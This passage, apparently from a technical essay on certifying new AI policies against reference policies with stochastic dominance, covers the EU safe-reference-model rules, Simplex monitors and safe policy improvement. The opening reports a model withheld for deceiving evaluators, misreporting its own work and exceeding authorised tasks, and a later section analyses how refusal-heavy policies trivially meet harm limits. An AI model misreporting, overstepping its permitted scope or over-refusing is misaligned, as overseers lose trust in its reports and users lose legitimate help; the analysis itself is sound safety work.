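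Between these two releases, OpenAI held back another, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said on 28 September that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not name.

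According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model also completed more complex tasks and was less prone to stopping before the work was done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This looks like a move from a lower bold share to a higher one, with more tasks done well and more done in ways the user had not allowed, so neither version would dominate the other.

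OpenAI has not published the rates behind the decision, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was or whether its failures were rare and serious or frequent and minor. It's also unclear how much the comparison with the predecessor mattered, because Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fixed standard that a model could miss even if it matched its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how honestly it reported its own work, and GPT-6.2 still omitted obstacles more often than GPT-6 did. OpenAI presumably judged this regression small enough to accept. If it compares the next version with its predecessor, the reference will be GPT-6.2, which includes the regression.

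### The European "safe reference model"

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) formally sets out when an earlier model may serve as a reference for the most advanced models. Independent experts drafted the chapter to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and signing is voluntary. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

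Appendix 2 of that chapter lets a developer treat a model as a "safe reference model" for a particular systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, under three conditions:

1. The model either was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
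2. The developer has sufficient knowledge of the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if three further conditions hold. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer knows of no difference between the models that would materially raise it. Where measurements or information are uncertain, the developer must leave a wide enough safety margin.

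A model that passes gets less scrutiny. Signatories need not publish summaries of their safety documents for it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that they can skip the independent external evaluation.

These benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, so a lower score is better. The comparison uses benchmark scores, not distributions of outcomes, and it concerns the harm a model could do more than the harm it does. This test suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A new flagship will usually fail it, because developers build flagships to be more capable. For example, OpenAI describes the GPT-6.2 models as its most capable yet for cybersecurity, so they could hardly count as similarly safe to GPT-6 Astra for the risk of cyberattacks.

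On a strict reading, the first condition also prevents long chains of comparisons. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled a reference has not completed the full process, so it can't become a reference itself. Every reference is then a fully assessed model, and small tolerances can't add up over successive comparisons. The exception is models that were on the market before July 2025, which can serve as references without a full assessment as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think them unsafe.

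A model can also lose its status as a safe reference, for instance if new evidence shows that its risks were greater than the developer believed. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference model that the newer model matches, or to complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. A developer that uses dominance constraints would need a similar rule and a record of the reference used to certify each release. If it finds that it undercounted the serious failures of one release, it has to re-examine every later release whose certificate depends on that release.

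## A hand-built safe controller as the reference

A developer who certifies each release against the previous one relies on every earlier measurement in the chain. Using a hand-built controller as the reference avoids this dependence. Its rule is explicit, for example "if the cooling water gets too warm, start another chiller", so an engineer can work out what it will do in a situation that has never come up, which nobody can do reliably for a person or a neural network.

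An engineer can sometimes also bound a controller's serious failure rate before it has run. If the engineer proves that the controller never fails seriously while its sensors work and demand stays within a stated range, then it can fail seriously only when one of those assumptions breaks. If that happens in at most one task in a hundred, the serious failure rate is at most .01, the figure for the Controller in the running example.

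Such a bound overstates the controller's failure rate, which makes the dominance constraint too easy to satisfy. The learned policy may fail as often as the reference, so if the controller actually fails in four of every thousand tasks and the developer enters the proven bound of ten, the policy can fail two and a half times as often as the controller and still pass.

### The Simplex arrangement

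A controller can also take over while the learned policy is running, which is hard to arrange with a human demonstrator or a model that responds too slowly. Engineers usually do this with the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems and update such systems while they ran. It has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the unverified part can be a learned policy or even a human pilot.

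In a typical design, the monitor repeats the same check many times a second:

1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates which states the system could reach in the next moment if the command goes through.
3. If the safe controller could still keep the system out of danger from all of those states, the command goes through. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a design for autonomous vehicles that does this calculation over short time horizons while the vehicle is operating. It identifies the switching rule as the main difficulty, because the designer has to draw a clear line between safe and unsafe states. In the traditional version, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) return control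 to the learned policy and retrain it after it proposes a potentially unsafe action.

The guarantee requires engineers to verify the monitor and the safe controller in advance, but it then holds even if the learned policy is full of bugs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof for the safe controller. This allows backups that are hard to verify, such as neural networks, but these backups lack the analysable behaviour that made a hand-built controller attractive as a reference.

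Using a controller as a backup is different from using it as a reference, and a developer can do either without the other. Suppose a monitor passes a tenth of the bold policy's tasks to the Controller. In every hundred tasks, the ten it passes on include five of the six that the bold policy would have failed seriously, and five that it would have done adequately. If the Controller does as well on these tasks as on any others, the combined system fails seriously in 1.1 per cent of tasks and averages 2.63, better than the bold policy alone on both counts. It easily dominates Previous. It doesn't dominate the Controller, because the monitor missed one failure in a hundred and the Controller added one in a thousand of its own. The flagged tasks may also be harder than usual for the Controller, which would make the result worse. (The rest of the example assumes that the developer has no such monitor.)

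### Strict about failures, lenient about quality

Safe controllers tend to have narrow outcome distributions because engineers build them mainly to keep a system safe. For example, a car that pulls over at the first sign of trouble rarely crashes, but it also rarely arrives on time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* says that safe controllers typically perform simple halt procedures or safe operations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not offer the same functions as the advanced one.

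The extreme case is a controller that scores exactly 2 on every task. A policy dominates it in the first order only if the probability of scoring below 2 is zero. Second-order dominance requires the same, because the controller's average shortfall below 2 is zero and the policy's must be no larger. With this reference, dominance in either order is therefore a worst-case limit, and a policy that scores below 2 on one task in a million violates it, however well it does on the rest.

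The Controller in the running example comes close to this, since it scores 2 on 85 per cent of tasks. The table gives cumulative probabilities, where lower is better.

| Outcome | Controller | Cautious policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | .01 | .01 | .06 |
| Poor or worse | .10 | .10 | .10 |
| Adequate or worse | .95 | .55 | .30 |

The last row is easy to satisfy, since it requires good results in only 5 per cent of tasks and the bold policy has them in 70 per cent. But the first row rules out any use of the bold policy, so this reference left the developer with only the cautious policy, whose average score is .20 lower than that of the unconstrained choice.

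With the Controller as the reference, partial improvements to the bold policy don't help either. If further training cuts its serious failures from 6 to 4 per cent, the permitted share is still zero, and it stays zero until the bold policy fails no more often than the Controller does. With Human as the reference, the developer could deploy the improved policy on every task. A developer using the Controller should put training effort into the rarest and worst failures, since other improvements won't reach users.

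### Copying the controller where data are thin

A controller can also shape the learned policy during training. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, train a policy from a fixed set of records, without letting it try anything in the real environment. They call the existing policy the baseline. The method needs the baseline itself, records of states, actions, rewards and next states, and a threshold N. It then works as follows:

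1. Count how often each action appears in the records for each state.
2. Wherever the count is below N, give that action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
3. Give the rest of the probability to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value.
4. Re-estimate the values under the new policy and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose the baseline takes action A 50 per cent of the time in some state, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. If the records contain hundreds of examples of A and B but only three of C, the new policy still takes C 20 per cent of the time and takes the better of A and B the other 80 per cent of the time. A variant lets the new policy take C less often but never more often. In most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, the variant performed better and more safely than the original, although the proof of safety doesn't cover it.

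The guarantee for the original method has the form

P( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ρ is the expected return, meaning the average total reward, π is the new policy, π_b is the baseline, ζ is a tolerance and δ is a small probability of error. So the guarantee concerns averages and not outcome distributions. With the Controller as the baseline, the bold policy would satisfy it with no tolerance at all, since it averages 2.54 against 1.94, and it fails seriously six times as often.

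The tolerance can also be too large to be useful. It shrinks with the square root of N and grows with the number of states and how far ahead the policy plans. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, a discount factor of .95 and 95 per cent confidence, N must be about 82,000 before the formula's main term is smaller than the largest possible loss. Laroche and colleagues used values of N such as 10 and 20 in their experiments on small environments. So in practice any protection comes from the copying, and the evidence for that protection is experimental.

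That evidence is fairly good. Laroche and colleagues generated a new set of records 100,000 times for such a grid and trained a policy on each. Ordinary training beat the baseline on average but quite often produced catastrophic policies, because it relied on estimates for actions that appeared only once or twice in the records. With the variant, even the worst 1% of trained policies beat the baseline on average. That 1% is taken over training runs, so it doesn't show how often any one policy fails. The results also depended on the baseline's quality. In randomly generated environments, a poor baseline was easy to improve on, and copying it was too cautious when there were few records. When the baseline was very good, only the copying methods were safe.

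Many hand-built controllers always take the same action in the same state. Their records then contain one action per state, every other action has a count of zero, and the method just reproduces the controller. These experiments mostly avoid the problem because their baselines chose actions at random. The developer needs more varied records, which means letting something other than the controller act some of the time. Laroche and colleagues tried records from a policy that moved at random, and their methods still outperformed the alternatives.

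In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) reduce the amount of data needed in two ways. They pool records from different states when the developer knows that the same probability governs them, as when a floor is equally slippery everywhere. They also discard an action when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of acting optimally. Across five small simulated environments and 1,024 random seeds, pooling cut the data requirement by more than a factor of 100 in two environments, and discarding actions cut it by a factor of about 100 in two, one of which was a taxi task.

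Some trained policies did worse than the baseline, and pooling made the drops larger because one wrong estimate then affected many states. Engelen and colleagues note that every drop was within the tolerance, but in the taxi task that tolerance was about 2,895 points. Their guarantee, too, is for expected return.

### A cooling system against its existing rules

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane that compared a learned policy with the existing controller at two sites. One site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The reference was each site's Sequence of Operations, a set of fixed rules for switching equipment on and off and setting temperatures and flows.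 Every five minutes, the learned policy discarded settings that it predicted would break an operating limit, then chose among the rest to reduce energy use.

Cooling demand depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building, so comparing one month with the next would have been misleading. Luo and colleagues matched the periods in three ways:

- The learned policy and the rules controlled the plant on alternate days for three months at each site.
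- The analysis left out the two hours after each handover, when the effects of the previous day's settings might linger.
- It compared hours only if they fell in the same band of outside temperature and the same band of cooling load, then averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each pair of bands.

The learned policy used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, perhaps because there are fewer choices to make when equipment runs near full capacity. The project had tuned the rules beforehand, so the savings over an average, untuned plant would probably be larger. The policy kept sensor readings within 24 limits most of the time, about as often as the rules did. Some limits were so tight that the rules broke them too.

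These savings are averages, but the same matching would support a test of dominance. A policy that dominates the rules within every pair of bands also dominates them overall, provided the pairs are weighted the same way for both. The developer would have to compare the distributions of hourly energy use within each pair, and separately the distributions of temperature, because energy use doesn't measure comfort or equipment safety.

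The rules were the backup as well as the reference. They took back control automatically if the learned policy broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action, and staff at either company could switch the policy off. A person at Trane then had to switch it back on. In a trial like this, the developer should normally count the hours after a takeover in the learned system's record, because leaving them out would remove the occasions when the policy had problems.

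*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the trial as its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Trials can also overstate savings by measuring only part of a building. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, cite a review of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the trial controlled only part of a building, and none of those 46 accounted for heat flowing in from neighbouring rooms. In Khabbazi and Kircher's simulated example, better control of a quarter of a building appeared to save $1.83 over five days, but heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the real saving was $0.62. Luo and colleagues avoided this error by controlling plants that served whole buildings.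 However, their policy's reward counted only the plant's own energy, so extra work by fans elsewhere would not have affected the reward.

### Refusing everything

Engineers can measure the state of a cooling plant or a vehicle and write down its limits, but they can do this for a conversation only when the task is narrow. Laroche and colleagues mention dialogue systems that experts design by hand and then optimize, and a hand-written script for booking a train ticket could be a good reference. For an assistant that answers questions on any subject, nobody can write a rule that separates safe replies from unsafe ones, let alone a simple rule that produces useful replies.

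A controller that refuses every request is simple enough to analyse. Suppose a developer measures only harm, scoring 1 for a serious failure and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. The controller then scores 0 on every task, so it passes a harm test against any reference, as long as the test has no margin. If it is used as the reference, no policy can beat it, and a policy can match it only by never failing seriously. Even the cautious policy, which fails in one task in a hundred, would be inadmissible.

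On the running example's full score, if a refusal counts as a poor result, a policy that refuses everything scores 1 on every task and fails as a candidate against all four references. It is still a very strict reference, because a policy with even one serious failure cannot dominate it at first or second order. A policy that never failed seriously would dominate it even if every result were poor, so passing is almost no evidence of quality.

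Refusal also gives the optimizer an easy way to meet a strict limit on harm. Suppose the developer has only the bold policy and the option to refuse, and requires that serious failures be no more frequent than the Controller's. If the developer refused tasks at random, it would have to refuse five out of six, and the average score would fall from 2.54 to 1.26. A policy that could tell which requests were risky would do better, but training would still favor refusing in uncertain cases unless the helpfulness reward or a second reference favored answering. The developer should therefore report how often a policy refuses alongside its harm results. The developer should also question the cost of 0 for a refusal, since refusing to tell someone what to do about an overdose can cause serious harm.

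## Measuring the reference without flattering or shortchanging it

When the reference is a controller, the developer can sometimes prove a bound on its failure rate. For other references, the developer has to collect a sample of results and use the sample's distribution in the constraint as if it were the true one. The constraint will be too strict if the sampled results happen to be better than the true distribution, and too loose if they happen to be worse.

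### Fifty tasks

Suppose the developer runs the previous version, whose true serious failure rate is 3 per cent, on 50 tasks. The probability of seeing no serious failure is .97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. If that happens, the constraint under either order of dominance requires the learned policy never to fail seriously, which no real policy can achieve.

Other samples lead to other mixes of the cautious and bold policies. The table considers only the limit on serious failures.

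| Serious failures in 50 tasks | Probability | Measured rate | Largest bold share admitted | True failure rate of that mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .22 | 0 | none | |
| 1 | .34 | .02 | .2 | .02 |
| 2 | .26 | .04 | .6 | .04 |
| 3 or more | .19 | .06 or more | 1 | .06 |

The measured rate is correct on average, but no single sample of 50 can give the true rate of 3 per cent, because that would require one and a half failures. About 44 per cent of the time, the developer admits a policy that fails more often than the version it replaces.

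If a reference policy has no failures in 50 tasks, the developer can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 6 per cent, because a policy that fails 5.8 per cent of the time would get through 50 tasks without a failure about one time in twenty. If the true rate is 3 per cent, it takes 152 tasks to bring the chance of seeing no failures below one in a hundred.

### A band around the whole distribution

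Dominance compares cumulative probabilities at every level, so the developer would like an error bound that holds at every level at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one. If F is the true cumulative distribution and F̂ the one from n independent results, then

P( |F̂(η) − F(η)| > ε at some level η ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to .05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 results, the band extends .043 on each side of the measured curve. Narrowing it to .005 on each side, the tolerance that let the policy drift over ten releases, requires about 73,800 results.

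With 1,000 results and a measured rate of .03, the band for the previous version's rate of serious failures runs from 0 to .073. To be sure of dominance, a developer has to compare the candidate with the lower end of the band, and then no candidate passes. If the developer gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt and uses the upper end, the bold policy passes at every level.

The band is this wide because it has the same width everywhere, so it must be wide enough for common events, whose rates are harder to estimate precisely than those of rare ones. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for a 3 per cent failure rate is about .011 on each side with 1,000 tasks, and narrows to .005 with about 4,500. If the developer splits the permitted error equally among the three levels of the running example, reaching .005 for serious failures takes about 6,700 tasks. Few developers need half-point accuracy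 for the rate of merely adequate results, so they can accept a wider interval there.

### Choosing the reference by its score

Random error in the measured scores does more harm when those scores are also used to choose the reference policy. Suppose ten versions of a system each have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and the developer tests each one on its own 400 tasks and takes the best scorer as the reference. Each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The best of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the chosen version appears to succeed about 83 per cent of the time. A new policy with a true success rate of 82 per cent would seem to fall short of the reference, although it is better than all ten versions.

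The same thing happens in the tail. If ten versions all have the previous version's 3 per cent failure rate, the one with the fewest failures in 400 tasks will show about 1.8 per cent. That limits the bold share to .16, but matching the previous version's share of good results requires at least .2, so no mix would pass under first-order dominance. The remedy is to retest the winner on tasks not used to choose it, and to use only the second result. Combining the two results would keep part of the inflation.

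Training creates the opposite bias, because the learned policy is fitted to the sample. Arvanitis (2025), in *Norm Constrained Empirical Portfolio Optimization with Stochastic Dominance*, studies portfolios that investors choose subject to second-order dominance over a benchmark in past data. Such a portfolio may not dominate the benchmark in reality, an error he calls false dominance. His remedy is to subtract from the objective a penalty for distance from the benchmark portfolio. A portfolio far from the benchmark then has to satisfy the dominance requirements by a margin, which bounds the probability of false dominance under certain conditions.

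The result is purely theoretical and assumes independent observations. The required penalty shrinks only with the d-th root of the sample size, where d is the number of assets. With ten assets, halving the penalty takes about a thousand times as much data. The penalty resembles the KL penalty in language-model training, but a neural network has far more than ten parameters, so a developer can't expect a useful bound from this formula. Testing on fresh tasks is the practical way to check for false dominance too.

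### Who has to prove what

Any finite sample leaves some doubt, so the developer has to decide which conclusion to draw when the evidence is unclear. The null hypothesis of a statistical test is the one that stands unless the data contradict it. Most tests of stochastic dominance take dominance as the null. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, object that failing to reject this null doesn't establish dominance, since a small sample rarely rejects anything. They take non-dominance as the null instead, so that rejecting it leaves dominance as the only possibility.

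The simplest illustration has three possible outcomes, which leave two cumulative probabilities to compare. Rejecting dominance requires strong evidence that the candidate is worse on at least one of them, while rejecting non-dominance requires strong evidence that it is better on both. Some samples justify neither rejection, for instance when the candidate is clearly better on one and about equal on the other.

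One test of non-dominance works in three steps:

1. At each level, subtract the candidate's measured cumulative probability from the reference's.
2. Divide by the standard error of the difference to get a t statistic.
3. Take the smallest t statistic, and conclude dominance only if it exceeds 1.645, the usual critical value for a 5 per cent error rate.

The test needs no correction for checking several levels, because the candidate has to pass all of them. Suppose the developer compares the cautious policy with Human on 1,000 separate tasks each, and the observed frequencies match the true probabilities. The t statistics are 4.3 for serious failures, 6.3 for poor or worse and 2.3 for adequate or worse, so the cautious policy passes. With 400 tasks each, the t statistic for adequate or worse would be only 1.4, and the policy would fail at the level furthest from any danger.

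A developer who optimizes against the constraint can end up with a policy that satisfies it but rarely passes the test. With Human as the reference, the developer chose a bold share of .6, which has exactly the people's serious failure rate of 4 per cent. That policy dominates Human, but because the true difference at the bottom level is zero, it passes only about one time in twenty, however many tasks the developer runs. To get a policy that will probably pass, the developer has to train with a margin. With 1,000 tasks each, a bold share of .2, which has a failure rate of 2 per cent, passes about five times in six, but its average score is 2.38, compared with 2.46 for a share of .6. With 10,000 tasks each, a share of about .46 has the same chance of passing and averages 2.43.

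Running both policies on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed if the policies tend to fail on the same ones. If people also fail every task that the 2 per cent policy fails, the developer needs about a third as many tasks to prove the difference in serious failures. The test must then allow for the correlation. A follow-up paper, *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance: Some Further Results*, extends the method to correlated samples and higher orders of dominance. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) also takes non-dominance as its null hypothesis and allows for people who don't answer a survey, a problem similar to graders leaving some tasks unscored.

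Arvanitis, McGee and Post (2026) point out that dominance is the right null hypothesis in many applications, such as checking whether a portfolio built to dominate a benchmark keeps doing so on new data. By the same reasoning, a developer could require proof of dominance before release and afterwards test for proof that it has failed. The second test is useful as an alarm, but a failure to reject dominance doesn't prove that it still holds.

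Developers also tend to check results as they arrive and stop when the test passes, which gives it many chances to pass by luck. In *Betting on Bets*, Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026) simulated three standard dominance tests under continuous monitoring and found that the false rejection rate soon exceeded the nominal 5 per cent and kept rising.

Their alternative treats testing as a series of bets. At each level, an imaginary sceptic starts with one dollar and stakes part of her money on every pair of results. She wins if the reference's result is at that level or worse and the candidate's is better than that level, loses in the opposite case, and otherwise keeps her stake. If the candidate is no better than the reference at that level, her fortune doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 per cent. The developer can therefore check it after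 every task. To establish dominance, the developer needs the smallest fortune across the levels to reach 20 dollars.

Arnold and colleagues show that tests of this kind eventually succeed if the candidate beats the reference by a fixed minimum gap at every level in a chosen range. Rejecting dominance is easier. In one simulation, their method did so with about 110 observations, while tests built on bands around the whole distribution needed between 390 and 3,800.

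### The tail that no test can certify

The test needs a chosen range because, however large the sample, the evidence at its extreme consists of one observation. If outcomes are continuous, as with a cost model's scores, and the candidate dominates the reference in the sample, then the worst result belongs to the reference. At that result the reference's measured cumulative probability is 1/N, where N is its sample size, and the candidate's is 0. Davidson and Duclos calculate that the t statistic there is √(N/(N − 1)), which is about 1.0005 for a sample of 1,000. The test needs 1.645, and more data only brings the statistic closer to 1.

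A better test wouldn't solve this. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2016) extends a 1988 theorem of Berger's to comparisons of two samples. For dominance over the whole range, no valid test at the 5 per cent level is more powerful than one that ignores the data and declares dominance at random one time in twenty. This is because a tiny change in the tail, too small for any sample to reveal, can create or destroy dominance.

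Davidson and Duclos therefore test dominance over a restricted range. In their example, which uses surveys of about 25,000 British and 49,600 American households, they could show at the 5 per cent level that a smaller share of people in Britain than in the United States fell below any given income from $1,550 to $5,680 a year, but they could not extend the claim to the very lowest incomes. They defend the restriction partly on ethical grounds, arguing that everyone below some income is so poor that their exact income should not affect the comparison.

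Their range still counts the people below its lower end but ignores how far below they are. A developer should treat serious failures the same way. With Human as the reference, a range that starts at serious failure correctly excludes the bold policy. A range that starts at "poor or worse" would let it through, because the bold policy produces poor or serious results half as often as Human does. The developer of a language model could pool all costs above some line into one category and compare how often each policy crosses it. That comparison would not measure severity beyond the line, so if some failures are far worse than others, they need their own category and enough tasks to fill it.

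The impossibility doesn't apply to the running example because its scores have only four values. Davidson and Duclos note that a test can establish dominance over the full range if outcomes are discrete and enough of the probability is at the ends. How much is enough depends on the sample size. A candidate that never fails would need roughly 270 tasks to reach the critical value against the Controller, which has a failure rate of .01, and about 27,000 against a reference that fails once in 10,000 tasks.

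Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues propose relaxing the definition instead. They rank each policy's results from worst to best and measure the share of ranks at which the new policy is worse. We can establish from samples that this share is small. In one of their examples, a new treatment has a higher average but does worse at a quarter of ranks. The measure has an obvious weakness for safety. The bold policy is worse than Human at only 2 per cent of ranks, but those are the ranks where it fails seriously and people do not.

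### When only the logs survive

A developer can't always run the reference again, because the people who produced the demonstrations may have left and nobody can write down the rule they followed. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, ask whether the copying method of Laroche and colleagues still works if the developer reconstructs the baseline from its records. They estimate the probability of each action in a state as the fraction of recorded visits to that state on which the baseline took it. In states with no records, they give every action the same probability.

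They prove that the reconstructed baseline still supports a guarantee about average return relative to the true one, with an extra tolerance of

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) √( (3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N ).

R_max is the largest reward per step, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and 2δ′ is the added probability of error. N counts complete runs because the steps within a run depend on each other, so a million steps from three runs give little information about how the baseline usually behaves. For a grid of 25 squares and four moves, with δ′ = .05, it takes 156 runs to bring this term below the largest possible loss, and about 15,600 to bring it below a tenth of that.

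They also tested a simulated helicopter that gets more reward the closer it is to a target corner. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of two sizes and reconstructed the baseline both by training a neural network and by counting similar situations. The trained policies in the table use a softer version of the copying method, which lets a policy depart from the baseline within a budget that actions with few records use up faster. All figures are average returns.

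| Policy | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Reconstruction, neural network | 1.47 | 1.88 |
| Reconstruction, counting | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Trained with the true baseline | 2.99 | 3.54 |
| Trained with the network's reconstruction | 2.48 | 3.30 |
| Trained with the counted reconstruction | 2.66 | 3.45 |

The reconstructions are useful for training but bad as standards. A developer who ran the neural-network reconstruction to measure the baseline would get 1.88, and would then accept a policy that scores 2.0 but is worse than the real baseline. The records contain the baseline's actual results, so the developer should build the reference distribution from those, rescoring them with the current graders if necessary. This distribution covers only the tasks in the records, so a comparison on new tasks would have to rely on the reconstruction.

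Even for training, the reconstruction did worse than the true baseline when data were short. With 3,000 steps, the policies trained on reconstructions beat the baseline's average in 76 and 79 per cent of the sets of records, compared with 99 per cent for those trained with the true baseline.

### A reference that the data do not cover

Sometimes the developer has the reference policy but only has records of some other policy. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) calls a guarantee weak policy improvement if it covers only the policy that collected the data, and strong policy improvement if it covers any reference the developer names. If a factory has a good control program but its years of records come from a different machine, only the strong kind is useful.

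Their method, Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning (ARMOR), collects every model of the environment that fits the records about equally well. It then chooses the policy π that solves

maximize over π the minimum over models M of J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref),

where J_M is the average return if M is true and π_ref is the reference. An imaginary opponent always picks the model that makes the policy look worst beside the reference. The guarantee follows in two steps. The reference scores exactly zero against itself in every model, so the best policy's worst case is at least zero. If the true environment is among the models, that policy is no worse than the reference in reality.

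*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives 1.0. The records contain only moves to the left, while the reference always goes right. A method that learns from the records alone would go left. ARMOR's opponent can pick a model in which the right end gives a high reward, and in that model the agent can keep up with the reference only by going right too.

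They tested the method on 14 sets of records for simulated robots, with a reference that imitated an expert and took actions absent from the records. They report that the learned policy was no worse than the reference on all 14 and strictly better on 5. But they counted the policy as no worse when its confidence interval overlapped the reference's, which is the same mistake as accepting dominance because a test failed to reject it. The 5 clear wins are stronger evidence. The reference was close to expert level, so there was little room for more.

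The guarantee concerns average return and assumes that the developer can ask the reference what it would do in any state, so the reference can't be a demonstrator who has left. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee breaks down if training doesn't find the opponent's best reply. The two-step argument would also work for dominance if the opponent could choose a non-decreasing utility function as well as a model, because the reference would still score zero against itself. Neither paper tries this extension.

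ARMOR also can't improve on a reference that is already the best policy for some model that fits the records, even a far-fetched one, because the opponent can pick that model and no other policy will do better under it. Running ARMOR again with its own result as the reference therefore gains nothing. Xie and colleagues conclude that the reference "defines the performance metric and learning goal".

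### A measuring procedure

A developer who can still run the reference could measure it as follows:

1. Fix the unit of outcome, the score levels and the worst category before seeing any results. Choose the reference, and stop tuning both policies.
2. Draw fresh tasks that nobody used to train, tune or select either policy. The number should come from the rarest failure that matters, and it should be enough that the candidate would probably pass if it is as good as the developer believes.
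3. Run both policies on every task, with the same time limits and tools. Count crashes, refusals and timeouts as results.
4. Give the results to the same graders in random order, without saying which policy produced them. If graders wrongly call 2 per cent of acceptable results serious failures, and only the candidate's results go to them, a candidate that fails on 1 per cent of tasks will look as bad as a reference that fails on 3.
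5. Test against the null of non-dominance, with a method for paired results, and set the sample size in advance or use a test that allows repeated looks.
6. Publish the reference's counts and an interval for each level alongside the verdict. Serious failures on 180 of 6,000 tasks mean a rate of 3 per cent, give or take 0.4. Three in 100 also make 3 per cent, but the true rate could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5.

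## When no policy can dominate the reference

Even a perfectly measured reference can be infeasible, meaning that no available policy dominates it. During training, an infeasible reference produces a constraint that stays violated while its multiplier keeps rising. Training that has gone badly, or not run long enough, looks the same. If a dominating policy exists, the developer needs better training. If none exists, the developer needs a weaker requirement or better policies to choose from. (If the reference looks unbeatable only because its sample was lucky, the developer should measure it again first.)

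This happens in the running example if the developer wants the new system to be as good as the previous version and as safe as the Controller, and requires first-order dominance over both. At every level, the new system's cumulative probability must then be no higher than the smaller of the two references'.

| Reference | 0 | 1 or below | 2 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | .03 | .15 | .50 |
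| Controller | .01 | .10 | .95 |
| Smaller of the two | .01 | .10 | .50 |

The bottom row describes an imaginary policy, the combined reference, that fails seriously in 1 per cent of tasks, gives good results in 50 per cent and averages 2.39. No mix of the cautious and bold policies dominates it, because the bold policy's share of the mix must be 0 to match the Controller's failure rate and at least .2 to match the previous version's rate of good results.

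### Minimizing the violation alone

Two quick checks can show early that a reference is infeasible. The developer trains one policy for the highest average score and another for the fewest serious failures, with no constraint on either. If the reference has a higher average or a lower rate of serious failure than any policy can reach, no policy dominates it in the first or second order. For example, the best of three people's independent attempts averages 2.78, while the bold policy averages only 2.54, so that reference is infeasible.

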